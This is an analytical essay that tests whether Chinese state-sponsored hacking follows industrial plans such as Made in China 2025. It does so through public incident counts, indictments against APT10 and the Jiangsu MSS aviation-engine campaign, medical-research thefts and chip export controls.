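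FireEye also described about a dozen corporate victims from late 2015 to mid-2016. Three groups had broken into four companies that make semiconductors or the chemicals used in them, although FireEye saw no data leave. Other intruders collected files on navigation software, which could be useful to an army or a company. The other victims included a media company, a logistics company and a healthcare organization. These cases are too few to show a change of direction, and they all come from networks FireEye could watch. A group that moved from FireEye's customers to companies with no monitoring would have disappeared from the count.

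### Lists of public cases

CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, has compiled 224 reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. The list includes recruited spies and dishonest employees as well as hackers. Where the compilers could identify the culprit and the purpose, 46 percent of cases involved hacking. The aim was commercial technology in 54 percent, military technology in 29 percent, and information on civilian agencies or politicians in 17 percent. The last three figures cover every kind of espionage, so they don't show what the hackers alone were after.

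The cases on the list vary widely in size. One entry covers 115 American victims of the PLA's Unit 61398, while another covers one man who stole trade secrets from Ford. The list also repeats some cases. The entries for April 2005 and April 2006 describe a theft of Space Shuttle data in identical words, and Alcoa appears both on its own and as one of the six victims in the 2014 indictment. A few repeats hardly affect a total of 224, but they matter more in counts by industry and year.

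The dates are a bigger problem for anyone testing the influence of a plan published in 2015. CSIS often lists a case under the year it became public, so Dongfan Chung, who began spying in 1979, appears under 2008. CSIS, which calls its list "more anecdotal than we would like", found that reported cases fell sharply after the 2015 pledge and recovered within a year. The fall could reflect less spying, less detection or less willingness to accuse China.

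The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Operations Tracker* covers operations by all governments since 2005 and attributes 77 percent of them to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It sorts them by what the hackers did, such as espionage or sabotage, which is little help in testing the plans. The Council acknowledges that it over-reports incidents in countries where English is widely spoken. It also started from existing collections, including one by CSIS, so agreement with the CSIS collection would not be independent confirmation.

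*Here to stay*, a paper from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, reports 240 Chinese attacks from 2005 to 2023 and 158 Russian ones, based on data from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC). State institutions were the most frequent targets of the Chinese attacks, at 32 percent. That share depends heavily on how EuRepoC selects incidents, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that political intelligence comes first. An attack on a ministry qualifies no matter who carried it out, but an attack on a chip company has generally qualified only if someone linked it to a state or a political motive, or made a public issue of it.

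The unit of counting matters as much as the selection of cases. The Strategist's *State-sponsored economic cyber espionage for commercial purposes on the rise* puts the number of reported cyber espionage operations by all states from 2014 to 2016 at about 40. FireEye found 262 compromises by Chinese groups alone in a period half a year longer. One operation can include dozens of compromises, so a chart that mixed the two units would show a surge or a collapse that never happened.

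### CrowdStrike's figures on technology companies

CrowdStrike's June 2026 report, which covers April 2025 to March 2026, is the most recent of these counts and deals most directly with AI. It attributes 58 percent of state-sponsored "targeted intrusions" against technology companies to China. It also attributes 47 percent of state-sponsored "hands-on-keyboard" operations against those companies to a single North Korean group, FAMOUS CHOLLIMA. In these operations, a person types commands on the victim's system instead of relying on malware alone. The group's members take remote jobs at technology companies under false identities, mainly to earn money for the North Korean government.

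The two percentages cannot be shares of the same total, because they add up to more than 105 percent and no intrusion belongs to both a Chinese group and a North Korean one. TechInformed, a technology news site, published the full breakdown of the targeted intrusions: China 58.5 percent, North Korea 22, Iran 14.6 and Russia 4.9. CrowdStrike left FAMOUS CHOLLIMA out of this breakdown because the group's many operations would have skewed it. So the 58 percent is China's share of the targeted intrusions, excluding those by the busiest state-sponsored group.

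If the two measures otherwise cover the same intrusions, which CrowdStrike does not say, including the North Korean group FAMOUS CHOLLIMA would lower China's share of state intrusions from 58.5 percent to roughly 31 percent, because all the other state groups together account for 53 percent of the total. Criminals carried out 65 percent of all hands-on-keyboard operations against technology companies, so counting them too would lower China's share to 11 percent at most. Leaving out the North Koreans is reasonable in a study of espionage, since they mostly want wages, but readers would not guess from the headline figure that anyone had been left out.

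The number of cases may also be small. The four percentages match 24, 9, 6 and 2 intrusions out of 41, but a larger total could also produce them, so this is only a guess. If the total is 41, one more or one fewer Chinese intrusion would change China's share by about a percentage point, and attributing a single case to the wrong country could change it by more than two.

CrowdStrike's technology sector includes computer hardware, semiconductors, software, and IT services and consulting, so a chip designer and an email hosting company count alike. Two Chinese groups ran campaigns that were not clearly aimed at technology. SUNRISE PANDA targeted technology companies' mail systems in East and Southeast Asia, which may have given it access to government messages. MURKY PANDA tried passwords on accounts at more than 340 mostly American organizations in many industries.

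Even if the 58 percent figure is correct, it does not show that Chinese hackers favor technology companies. That would require comparing it with their share of state-sponsored intrusions against hospitals, banks and retailers. If that share were also 58 percent, the figure would reflect only how much of all state-sponsored hacking is Chinese. CrowdStrike's statement that five Chinese groups targeted technology more than any other industry is better evidence of a preference. But criminals also favor the industry. Extortion gangs named 572 technology companies on the websites where they threaten to publish stolen data, far more than in any other sector.

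CrowdStrike's press release, titled "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build", makes a stronger claim about AI than the company's summary of the findings. In the summary, CrowdStrike reasons that China wants self-sufficiency in emerging technologies, "so AI capabilities are likely a high-value target". The company inferred this from Chinese policy, not from a count of AI thefts. The inference may well be correct, but it cannot be used as evidence that hackers follow Chinese policy, because it assumes that they do.

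CrowdStrike (2026) also reported, in its annual review of all industries, that Chinese activity rose 38 percent in 2025. The largest increase, 85 percent, was in logistics, which is not one of the ten sectors in Made in China 2025. (A large percentage rise can still mean few intrusions if there were few to begin with.)

### The victims of APT10

In December 2018 American prosecutors charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, alleging that they belonged to APT10 and worked with the MSS's Tianjin bureau. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein said that many of the companies recently targeted by Chinese defendants were in Made in China 2025 sectors. Readers can check this against the indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong* (2018), which sorts 31 of the victims by line of business.

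The indictment describes two campaigns. In the first, which began in about 2006, the hackers emailed malicious attachments to technology companies and government agencies. For example, they sent a helicopter manufacturer a message about "C17 Antenna problems". In the second, from 2014, they broke into companies that run other organizations' computer systems and used that access to reach the clients. The table compares the victims with the plan. Its last column is a judgment, and readers could reasonably disagree about some rows.

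| Victims | Number | Closest sector in the plan | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First campaign, from 2006** | | | |
| Aviation, space or satellite companies | 7 | Aviation and space equipment | Clear |
| NASA centers | 2 | Aviation and space equipment | Clear |
| Communications technology | 3 | Information technology | Clear |
| Maritime technology | 1 | Offshore equipment and high-tech ships | Clear |
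| Electronic systems or laboratory instruments | 3 | Information technology or medical devices | Doubtful |
| Oil and gas | 1 | None | None |
| **Second campaign, from 2014** | | | |
| Biotechnology | 1 | Biopharmaceuticals | Clear |
| Telecommunications or consumer electronics | 3 | Information technology | Doubtful |
| Commercial or industrial manufacturing | 3 | Depends on the product | Doubtful |
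| Healthcare | 1 | Medical devices | Doubtful |
| Automotive supplier | 1 | New energy vehicles | Doubtful |
| Consulting | 2 | None | None |
| Finance, mining and drilling | 3 | None | None |

Fourteen of the 31 victims are clear matches, eleven are doubtful and six match nothing. The match rate is 45 percent if the doubtful ones are counted as misses and 81 percent if they are counted as hits.

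The timing weakens the claim that the plan guided the hackers. In the first campaign, 13 of 17 victims clearly match a plan that came out nine years after the campaign began. In the second campaign, which took place mostly after the plan came out, only 1 of 14 does. This is partly because prosecutors described the second group of victims more vaguely, and because companies in every industry outsource their computing. Still, the plan can't explain thefts that happened before it existed. More probably, the planners and the hackers were responding to the same long-standing weaknesses, or the hackers were following earlier plans, such as the 2006 science plan, which included a large-aircraft project.

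The table leaves out at least 25 technology companies, in fields such as factory automation, drug manufacturing and computer processors, because the indictment does not give the number in each field. Many of these would match the plan. The table also leaves out the US Navy, from which APT10 allegedly took the personal details of more than 100,000 people, data that would be of no use to a manufacturer. It is also unclear which files the group wanted from the clients in the second campaign, because it usually deleted its copies of the stolen files from the victims' machines to hide what it had taken.

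### How much a match proves

An example with invented numbers shows why a high match can mean little. Suppose 70 percent of the companies with technology worth stealing are in sectors covered by the plan. Hackers who have never read the plan and choose among these companies at random will hit a plan sector 70 percent of the time. Suppose hackers who follow the plan hit one 90 percent of the time.

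A match, or a victim inside the plan, is then only 1.3 times as likely if the hackers follow the plan as if they don't (90 divided by 70). A miss, or a victim outside the plan, is three times as likely if they don't follow it (30 divided by 10), so one miss outweighs four matches. If the plan covered just 10 percent of such companies, each match would be nine times as likely if the hackers followed it, and a handful of matches would be persuasive.

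Nobody has measured the real base rate, but it is probably high because the plans cover so much of advanced industry. Grey Dynamics' *Made in China* cites a book by Nicholas Eftimiades, a writer on Chinese espionage, for the claim that more than half of China's economic espionage worldwide aims at objectives in Made in China 2025. Under the invented numbers, that share could be lower than chance would produce. If Eftimiades was counting narrower technologies rather than whole sectors, the base rate would be lower and the finding more impressive.

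The Washington Times (2020) reported that Justice Department prosecutions since 2015 had involved eight of the plan's ten sectors. Relatively few cases are needed to cover that many sectors by chance. If prosecutors brought sixteen cases that fell on the ten sectors at random, each sector would have an 18.5 percent chance of having no cases (0.9 to the sixteenth power). On average, about eight of the ten would have at least one.

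Even when the base rate is high, a large, representative sample could reveal a difference, because across several hundred intrusions a match rate of 90 percent is easy to distinguish from one of 70 percent. The published cases are too few and not representative enough for that.

### Where China still lags

A better test is to compare sectors within the plan. If hackers simply follow the plan, they should target all ten sectors. If they are filling gaps in Chinese technology, they should concentrate on the sectors where China is still behind and lose interest in those where it has caught up.

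The scorecard that Blaugher and colleagues prepared for the US-China Commission in November 2025 can help identify those sectors in advance. China met most of its targets in electric vehicles, electrical equipment, ships, space equipment, and biopharmaceuticals and medical devices. Results were mixed in chips, aviation and new materials. Chinese suppliers were supposed to provide half of the country's semiconductors by 2020 but provided 16.6 percent. They were also supposed to provide half of its chip-making equipment by 2020, but their share was 16 percent in late 2024.

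The staff attributed the failures partly to markets where a few strong foreign companies tightly control specialized intellectual property. Theft should be most tempting in those markets, though stolen files cannot replace the years of investment these industries also require.

China can miss a target in an industry where it has no technological gap. It missed its export goals for rail equipment but is a world leader in that industry. Its share of world production capacity for older kinds of chips rose from 19 percent in 2015 to 33 percent in 2023. The test therefore has to separate advanced chips from older ones, and airliners from satellites, but the published counts rarely do. The APT10 indictment groups aviation and space companies together, which mixes a sector where China fell short with one where it largely succeeded. CrowdStrike's technology sector includes both chipmakers and consultants.

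Cause and effect are also hard to separate. China may have caught up in a sector because its hackers had already stolen from the leading companies. Heavy hacking in a sector where China has succeeded would therefore count against the gap theory only if it continued after China had caught up.

The one academic study that bears directly on the question gives little support to the theory that states steal mainly what they cannot make. *Who spies on whom?* (Akoto 2024) found that economic cyber espionage tends to be common between countries with similar products and manufacturing, whereas the theory predicts that it would be common between countries with different ones. However, two countries can make the same kinds of goods at very different levels of quality, as China and the United States do with chips. The finding is therefore weaker evidence against the idea that states steal better versions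 of what they already make.

### Forecasts from the 15th Five-Year Plan

Two publications have used the new plan to predict where Chinese hackers will go next. *Wondering where China's cyber effort will go next?* (2026), published on The Strategist, an Australian think tank's commentary site, predicts that they will target semiconductors, advanced manufacturing, industrial software and the infrastructure behind AI. It argues that earlier plans "were followed by" espionage against the sectors they favored, citing the hacking of telecommunications companies for 5G data after the 13th plan made 5G a priority. But hackers had shown interest in some of these sectors before those plans. FireEye, for example, saw a Chinese group inside a semiconductor company in 2012.

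*Capability Gaps as Targets* (2026), from PolySwarm, a company that sells malware analysis, is more detailed. It lists nine target industries and ten countries, and PolySwarm expects most of the change within 12 to 24 months, or by April 2028. The list of industries is too broad for a useful test, since Chinese groups already hack all nine. PolySwarm's prediction that hackers will move from large companies to smaller suppliers, startups and universities is more informative. In the chip industry, it expects more intrusions at packaging firms and suppliers of materials. These predictions could be tested if someone first established how often such organizations are hacked now.

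PolySwarm treats biotechnology as a gap in China's capabilities, but the Commission's staff found that China had met most of its biopharmaceutical targets. If Chinese hackers break into drug companies less often over the next few years, that would favor the theory that they go after gaps over the simpler idea that they follow the plan.

A forecast from 2016 covered so many industries that later intrusions were almost bound to confirm some of it. CIO's *China's next five-year plan offers preview of cybersecurity targets* quoted CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers, who called the previous plan "effectively a road-map of everything China was going to target". For the plan that followed, CrowdStrike's *China Global Threat Report* listed likely targets that included nuclear power, airlines, ride-sharing apps, health insurers, cattle producers, news media and think tanks. The list did not include AI. The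 two 2026 forecasts would have been easier to test if they had named industries that the hackers will leave alone, but neither does.

### What would settle the question

Security companies know how many customers they monitor in each industry, so they could publish intrusions per thousand customers instead of totals and percentages. Readers could then see whether chip companies suffer more Chinese intrusions or only buy more protection. Surveys can reach victims who never go public, but they rely on the victims' guesses about who attacked them. In one survey that MERICS cites, the share of German companies reporting attacks from China rose from 30 percent in 2021 to 43 percent in 2022.

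A proper test would also need a precise description of what each victim makes and the date of each break-in, since public accusations can come a decade later. Whoever assigns victims to sectors should not know the attacker's nationality. Attributions should rest on technical evidence, not on the choice of victim. Mass break-ins like those Vanderlee described in the Exchange campaign should be analyzed separately, because in a simple count of servers, those hit by indiscriminate hackers would far outnumber those hit by selective ones.

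With such data, researchers could compare Chinese intrusions in a field before and after a new plan made it a priority, then do the same for intrusions by criminals and by Russian or Iranian groups. AI would be a good field to start with because it rose so quickly in the plans. Comparing with other hackers would be essential, since AI companies are now so valuable that thieves of every kind have reason to break into them.

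## Aerospace and biotechnology

Court papers sometimes show what hackers wanted from their victims, which a count of victims cannot. American prosecutors have described thefts from aviation companies and medical researchers, and both fields fall within sectors covered by China's industrial plan, Made in China 2025. The hackers may have been serving that plan, responding to an emergency or trying to make money. It is usually harder to tell whether the thefts helped a Chinese product.

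### The engine China lacked

Comac, a state-owned company, builds the C919, a single-aisle airliner with 150 to 170 seats, to compete with Airbus and Boeing. *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Aboulafia, 2025) traced the aircraft to the five-year plan for 2006 to 2010. In February 2007 the State Council declared that China needed a large jetliner, and the project won official approval in May 2008.

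Aboulafia, an aviation consultant, called engines the weakest link in China's plans for civil aviation. Only three companies in the West build commercial jet engines: General Electric (GE) and Pratt & Whitney in the United States, and Rolls-Royce in Britain. The French company Safran builds them with GE through a joint venture, CFM International. At its peak, China took 22 percent of the world's large jetliners, so suppliers of other airliner parts that wanted access to this market had to form joint ventures with Chinese companies and share technology. The engine makers refused to share anything important about design or production.

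China's planners wanted an engine that Chinese companies could not make, and foreign companies would sell the engine but not the knowledge needed to make it. Comac therefore chose a CFM engine, the LEAP-1C, while a state-owned manufacturer worked on a Chinese alternative, the CJ-1000A. If hackers go after gaps in Chinese technology, engines were an obvious target.

### The Jiangsu campaign

In October 2018 American prosecutors charged ten people over a series of intrusions between January 2010 and May 2015. Two of them, Zha Rong and Chai Meng, were officers of the MSS's Jiangsu branch. Five were hackers who allegedly worked under the branch's direction, two were employees of a French aerospace manufacturer, and the tenth was a friend of one of the hackers.

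The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Zhang Zhang-Gui* (2018), alleges that the group wanted data on a turbofan, the usual type of airliner engine, that the French manufacturer was developing with an American company. A Chinese state-owned company was working on a comparable engine at the time. The indictment does not mention the C919 and names only one of the 13 victims, Capstone Turbine. Later court papers and news reports identify the French manufacturer as Safran.

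| Victims | Business | Connection to the engine, or use to the hackers |
|---|---|---|
| Safran | French aerospace manufacturer with an office in Suzhou, in Jiangsu | Helped develop the engine |
| Three companies in Massachusetts, Arizona and Oregon | Aerospace | Made parts for the engine |
| Two British companies, one French and one in Wisconsin | Aerospace | None stated |
| A multinational conglomerate | Consumer and commercial products, aerospace systems | None stated |
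| Capstone Turbine, Los Angeles | Gas turbines | Its website could infect visitors |
| A San Diego company | Technology | Held commercial data; its website could infect visitors |
| A company operating in San Diego and elsewhere | Critical infrastructure | None stated |
| An Australian company | Registration of web domains | Gave the hackers control of the San Diego technology company's domains |

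Nine of the 13 companies worked in aerospace, but prosecutors connected only four to the engine. The hackers broke into at least one of the others only to reach another network.

The earliest intrusion in the indictment was on January 8, 2010, when the hackers got into Capstone's network, created an email account there and used it to send a test message to Zhang Zhang-gui, a member of the group. Over the next two years another member, Liu Chunliang, registered web domains that resembled those of the victims, including one that differed from Capstone's only in the order of two letters. In 2012 the group planted malware on Capstone's website to infect visitors, a technique known as a watering hole attack.

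The hackers got into the Arizona parts maker through a malicious email in May 2012. That December, Liu gave a colleague a login and instructions for packaging and removing data with little risk of detection. Two months later, someone used the same method to compress a file of the company's confidential data. The hackers continued to use the server until May 2013.

They also learned from other hackers. In August 2013 Liu sent the same colleague a news article about how the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group, had broken into the Australian registrar. In December the Chinese hackers used that method to take over the San Diego technology company's domains. By mid-January they had reached about 40 of the company's computer systems.

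The group relied on employees at Safran. In November 2013 a Jiangsu intelligence officer met Tian Xi, a product manager in the Suzhou office, at a restaurant. The officer later offered to bring Tian "the horse", meaning malware, and suggested that Tian take French colleagues to dinner so the officer could pretend to run into them. In December the officer asked Tian three times whether the malware was in place. On January 25, 2014, Tian installed it on a company laptop from a USB drive and reported that "the horse was planted this morning."

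The officer had also recruited Gu Gen, who managed the Suzhou office's IT infrastructure and security. In February an infected computer contacted one of the hackers' domains, and American law enforcement alerted the French authorities. When the French asked Gu to investigate the domain, the officer warned Chai, and someone deleted the domain within hours.

Later that year the hackers used one of Safran's web domains to infect a computer at the Oregon parts maker. They stole commercial data until May 2015, when the parts maker found and removed the malware, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal*.

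The messages prosecutors quote are much better evidence of state direction than shared malware or the choice of victims. If they are genuine, they show that MSS officers supervised the Safran intrusion as it happened and reported on it to Zha, a division director. The messages do not show who first told the MSS that China needed the engine data.

At least one member of the group also seems to have had private interests. Prosecutors allege that Zhang gave some of the malware to a friend, Li Xiao, who used it against the San Diego technology company for the two men's own criminal purposes. A state operation and a private one using related tools could therefore target the same company.

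Adam Braverman, then the US attorney in San Diego, complained that the hackers had chosen to steal commercially available products instead of buying them. Comac was already buying its engines from the company that Safran and GE owned, but it could not buy the ability to make them.

### CrowdStrike's list of suppliers

In October 2019 CrowdStrike published a report linking the Jiangsu campaign to the C919. CrowdStrike calls the group behind the campaign Turbine Panda, while Mandiant calls it APT26. The report found that several of the group's victims were also foreign suppliers for the aircraft. Computer Weekly's *Researchers reveal the cyber campaign that built China's new airliner* lists GE, Honeywell, Kidde and Rockwell Collins among the C919's suppliers.

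The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks because few companies make major aircraft systems, and the large ones supply many kinds of airliner. A hacker who wanted technology for a fighter jet, or for any other civil aircraft, would have broken into some of the same companies. The parts makers in the indictment are stronger evidence because prosecutors say three of them worked on one particular engine.

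According to Roll Call's *Report underground hackers and spies helped China steal jet secrets* (2019), CrowdStrike found that the hacking began a month after Comac's engine deal and thought Comac had probably given the MSS its task. However, the indictment dates the conspiracy from no later than January 8, 2010, so it may have started before the deal. CrowdStrike also called the process by which state-owned companies pass their needs to the intelligence services "relatively opaque", as quoted in Security Affairs' *China-linked cyberspies Turbine PANDA targeted aerospace firms for years*. Its account of Comac's role is a plausible inference from the engine deal, the victims and the dates.

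*Building China's Comac C919 airplane involved a lot of hacking, report says* reported CrowdStrike's view that the insiders were a fallback for the rare occasions when the hackers couldn't get in. The indictment does not quite support this for Safran. An officer approached Tian in November 2013, two months before Gu reported that the company was warning staff about a fake email. Earlier hacking attempts may have failed, but the recruitment and the hacking seem to have gone on at the same time.

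### The trial of Xu Yanjun

Xu Yanjun is the only Jiangsu officer in these cases to have been tried by a jury. He joined the MSS in 2003 and rose to deputy division director in the Jiangsu bureau responsible for scientific and technical intelligence. His job was to obtain foreign military and commercial aviation technology, according to the appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Xu* (Davis, 2024). He worked with Zha and Chai, the two officers charged over the hacking.

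From 2013, Xu and his colleagues invited engineers from foreign aviation companies to lecture in China, and paid their travel costs and a fee. Chinese experts from state-owned aviation companies or a university in Nanjing told Xu in advance what technology they wanted, met the visitors, and then assessed what they had learned and whether to ask for more. So at least some of the demand came from engineers who knew what Chinese companies lacked, and a published plan would have been far too general to guide their questions.

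In 2017 Xu's group invited David Zheng, a GE engineer who specialized in composite fan blades, the large blades at the front of a jet engine, to give a lecture. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury convicts Chinese official of espionage crimes, attempting to steal trade secrets*, no other company had duplicated GE's composite fan. Before the trip Zheng copied five export-controlled company training documents to a personal computer. After the lecture a man who claimed to work for the university gave Zheng $3,500, which Zheng understood to be from Xu.

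The FBI questioned Zheng that November, and Zheng agreed to cooperate. Xu then asked for a directory of the files on Zheng's work computer and sent a list of "domestic requirements". The two arranged to meet in Belgium, and Zheng was to bring the computer. Belgian police arrested Xu there on April 1, 2018, with $7,000 in cash, blank memory cards and an empty hard drive. Investigators seized four phones from Xu and a colleague. Someone remotely wiped one of the four, but investigators found work documents and messages on Xu's phones.

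A jury convicted Xu of conspiring to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets, and of attempting to do both. In November 2022 the judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Xu's lawyers argued on appeal that some jurors might have convicted him because of the Safran hacking and others because of the approach to GE. Davis and the two other judges rejected this because the jury had to agree only that a conspiracy existed, not on which acts Xu took to further it. The verdict therefore confirms that Xu conspired to steal aviation secrets, but it does not show that every juror accepted the government's account of the Safran intrusion.

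The judge estimated that Xu had intended to cost GE about $50 million, a figure that does not measure actual loss. Zheng was already working for the FBI when Xu asked for the computer. The judge based the estimate on GE's yearly profit from commercial engines, assuming that a Chinese competitor would capture 1 percent of the business for one year. Probation officers started from the cost of developing an engine and put the intended loss at between $65 million and $150 million, while Xu's lawyers argued for zero.

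President Biden shortened Xu's sentence in November 2024, after Xu had spent about six and a half years in custody. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Executive Grant of Clemency* (2024) cites the national interest as the reason. The Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal* reported that Biden also granted clemency to two other Chinese nationals, and that China released the Americans Mark Swidan, Kai Li and John Leung.

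### What the dates say about a shift

The Jiangsu hacking described in the indictment ended the month the State Council published Made in China 2025. Like APT10's first campaign, it came too early to be explained by that plan, but earlier policy might explain it. The five-year plan that first mentioned a large airliner took effect in 2006, the aircraft won approval in 2008, and the hackers were at work by January 2010. This sequence is some of the best evidence that Chinese hacking follows industrial policy, though it dates the connection to well before 2015.

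The PLA thefts from steel, solar and nuclear companies that prosecutors described in 2014 took place between 2006 and 2014, so they overlapped with the MSS thefts from engine makers. The public heard about the steel companies first, but the Jiangsu case has a docket number from 2013, so prosecutors had probably opened it before they announced the charges against the PLA officers. Part of the apparent move from ordinary commercial secrets to strategic technology may therefore be due to the order in which prosecutors made their cases public.

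A real shift could still have happened without any group changing its targets. If the PLA largely stopped hacking companies after 2014 and the MSS carried on as before, strategic technology would make up a larger share of the remaining hacking. Aviation fits this explanation fairly well. Xu was recruiting engineers before the plan came out and was still doing so three years later. Another indictment Vanderlee described charges an employee of an American aerospace company with conspiring to steal turbine technology between 2016 and 2018.

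Those two later cases depended on employees, while the earlier campaign relied mainly on hacking. Spies may have turned to recruitment after Xi's 2015 pledge, which covered only hacking, but two cases are too few to show which method the MSS used more.

### Did the stolen data help?

CrowdStrike believed that the makers of the Chinese engine had very likely benefited from stolen files, though it was hard to say whether the engine was a direct copy, according to the technology news site My TechDecisions. Aboulafia was more cautious, writing that joint ventures and "probably" the theft of intellectual property had helped China make progress with engines and aircraft systems. Neither identified a particular part or process that came from stolen files.

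The CJ-1000A has progressed slowly for an engine whose developers supposedly had years of stolen data. They planned to finish the first one in 2016 but completed it in December 2017, and they missed their 2020 target for putting the engine into service. This version relied heavily on Western suppliers, so the United States and its allies could have stopped production with an embargo. The developers then had to redesign it as an entirely Chinese engine, which observers first saw in flight in March 2023. In early 2025 Aboulafia expected even the revised 2030 date to slip.

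The outlook has since improved. In *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步*, the Chinese journalist 于 (2026) cited a South China Morning Post report that the engine had passed most of its certification tests and could win approval in 2027 or 2028. The tests include ice, water and bird strikes. Engineers would then have to test the engine on the C919, because a new engine changes the loads on the wings and structure. The C919s in service still fly with the LEAP-1C, almost seventeen years after the first charged intrusion.

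China's earlier aircraft also show that access to a foreign design, whether stolen or licensed, does not guarantee a good aircraft. Aboulafia called the Y-10, a Chinese airliner that first flew in 1980, a stolen copy of the Boeing 707. It performed so badly that the project ended after two prototypes. By most accounts, Comac's C909 derives from the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, which China once built under license. The MD-80 was a larger plane, so the C909 carries too much structure for its size. It weighs 705 pounds per passenger when empty, compared with 619 for its Brazilian competitor.

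Stolen engine data could still have helped Chinese engineers avoid some mistakes. They may also have used it in military engines, since Aboulafia considers military and civil engine development closely tied. A Chinese engine can also be worth having even if it is less profitable than a Western one. In 2025 the Trump administration temporarily suspended exports of the LEAP-1C engine to China. Wang Jian, a former chief engineer at a China Southern Airlines base, told the South China Morning Post that the importance of having a domestic engine went far beyond commerce. The theft therefore looks much more like part of an industrial plan than an attempt to make a profit, and the fear of an embargo makes it partly a matter of national security.

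### Cancer research and COVID-19

The tenth sector of Made in China 2025 covers biopharmaceuticals and advanced medical devices, but medical research also has uses beyond industrial policy. Hospitals may want a treatment as much as drug companies do, and a government facing an epidemic may want any information it can get.

In August 2019 it emerged that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had targeted several American cancer institutes for their research. Kianpour (2021), in *Socio-Technical Root Cause Analysis of Cyber-enabled Theft of the U.S. Intellectual Property*, attributed this to APT41 and suggested China's growing number of cancer cases and its five-year plans as possible motives. Cancer had become the country's leading cause of death, and China recorded about 4.3 million new cases in 2018. Both explanations are reasonable, but Kianpour offered no evidence from the hackers favoring one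 over the other. APT41 also has a history of hacking for money. Its earliest known operations, in 2012, targeted the video game industry, and it began spying for the state about two years later.

The disclosure came before COVID-19 was known, so Chinese hackers were interested in medical research before the pandemic. The more detailed criminal charges, however, concern the pandemic.

In July 2020 prosecutors charged Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi, the two freelancers who allegedly hacked for their own profit with help from MSS officers in Guangdong. Vanderlee wrote that Mandiant had followed the same activity since 2012 and had evidence of it from as early as 2009. The pair's alleged interests included pharmaceuticals, healthcare research, defense, energy, construction, and media and entertainment. Some of these match the plan, but the full list looks more like the work of people who stole whatever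 they could sell. Vanderlee also described an interest in COVID-19 vaccines, but not a successful theft. The pair had been active for more than a decade by then, which suggests that the pandemic gave an existing business a new opportunity.

In early 2020, APT41 tried to break into a wide range of organizations through flaws in equipment and software from Citrix, Cisco and Zoho. The campaign affected more than 75 of Mandiant's customers in 20 countries, including pharmaceutical, aerospace and energy companies. The hackers seem to have worked from a list of internet-connected devices, since they tried the Cisco attack only on Cisco devices. They may have chosen some victims as much for their equipment as for their research, so an intrusion at a drug company was not necessarily an attempt to steal vaccine research.

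Prosecutors allege a more deliberate search for COVID-19 research in the case against Xu Zewei, who is not Xu Yanjun. Italian police arrested Xu Zewei on July 3, 2025, at the request of the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Arrest of Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker*, the nine-count indictment covers intrusions between February 2020 and June 2021 and also names Zhang Yu. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the hackers allegedly targeted American universities, and virologists and immunologists working on vaccines, treatments and tests. Prosecutors say Xu acted on orders from the MSS and its Shanghai bureau and reported back to officers there.

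The timing of the alleged intrusions suggests that the health emergency, more than the industrial plan, motivated them. They began within weeks of the first reports of the new virus, when governments wanted to know how it spread and how to treat it. Hackers following the industrial plan would have had reason to target drug companies long before then, and to take manufacturing methods as well as academic research. The two motives are hard to separate completely, because a successful vaccine would have met an urgent need and also helped a priority industry.

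Prosecutors also accuse Xu Zewei of taking part in the Microsoft Exchange attacks of early 2021. If both allegations are true, the same contractor went from targeting particular scientists to joining a largely indiscriminate campaign in about a year. A hacker's victims in one operation may therefore be a poor guide to what he seeks in the next.

The case has gone further than most cases against Chinese hackers. In April 2026 an Italian court ruled that Italy could extradite Xu, and Giorgia Meloni's government decided to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Italy Decides to Extradite Chinese Man US Wants for Hacking* (2026). Italy extradited him on April 25, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese state-sponsored contract hacker extradited from Italy*. Xu then appeared in federal court in Houston and remained in custody pending a detention hearing set for April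 30. A trial would let defense lawyers challenge the evidence that the MSS ordered the thefts.

None of these medical cases has a known connection to a Chinese drug or vaccine. China's first widely used COVID-19 vaccines relied on inactivated virus, a decades-old method, rather than the mRNA technology that American and German companies used. Stolen research might still have helped Chinese scientists design a trial or avoid a treatment that did not work, but such help would not be detectable in the finished product.

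## Semiconductors and AI chips

For years Chinese companies could buy the best foreign chips without learning how to make them. In October 2022 the United States cut off sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Chinese factories could not replace the lost supply, which gave China's intelligence services new reasons to take an interest in the industry.

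### Why a stolen design is not enough

Engineers design a chip with specialized software. A factory then builds it on a silicon wafer over several months, in hundreds of steps that print patterns with light, etch them and add thin layers of material. Small errors ruin chips, so profit depends on the yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. Engineers raise the yield by adjusting machine settings over many production runs, and much of what they learn goes unwritten.

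Chip factories also need machines that very few companies make. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the ones that print the finest patterns, and the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China. Chinese factories therefore can't yet use the stolen design of a leading AI chip to make an equally good chip in large numbers, and stolen manufacturing recipes are of limited use without the right machines. This largely explains why China missed its chip targets so badly. Stolen designs are more useful for older kinds of chips, such as those in cars and bank cards, because Chinese factories already have suitable equipment.

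The 2022 rules covered the A100 and H100, chips from the American company Nvidia that were in high demand among AI developers. Nvidia then designed slower versions for Chinese customers, and Washington restricted those a year later. The table shows how the controls probably changed the value of different things to China, as inferred from the rules rather than from evidence found in intrusions.

| What China might collect | Before October 2022 | Since then |
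|---|---|---|
| Chip designs | Helped Chinese designers catch up | Still useful, but the best foreign factories can no longer freely make advanced AI chips for Chinese customers |
| Manufacturing know-how | Helped factories get more out of imported machines | More valuable, because factories have to manage without the newest machines |
| Information on supply chains | Useful mainly in price negotiations | Shows which suppliers and middlemen can still deliver restricted goods |
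| Information on export policy | Of little interest to a company buying chips | Gives companies time to stockpile before a new rule |
| Finished AI chips | On open sale | Worth smuggling |

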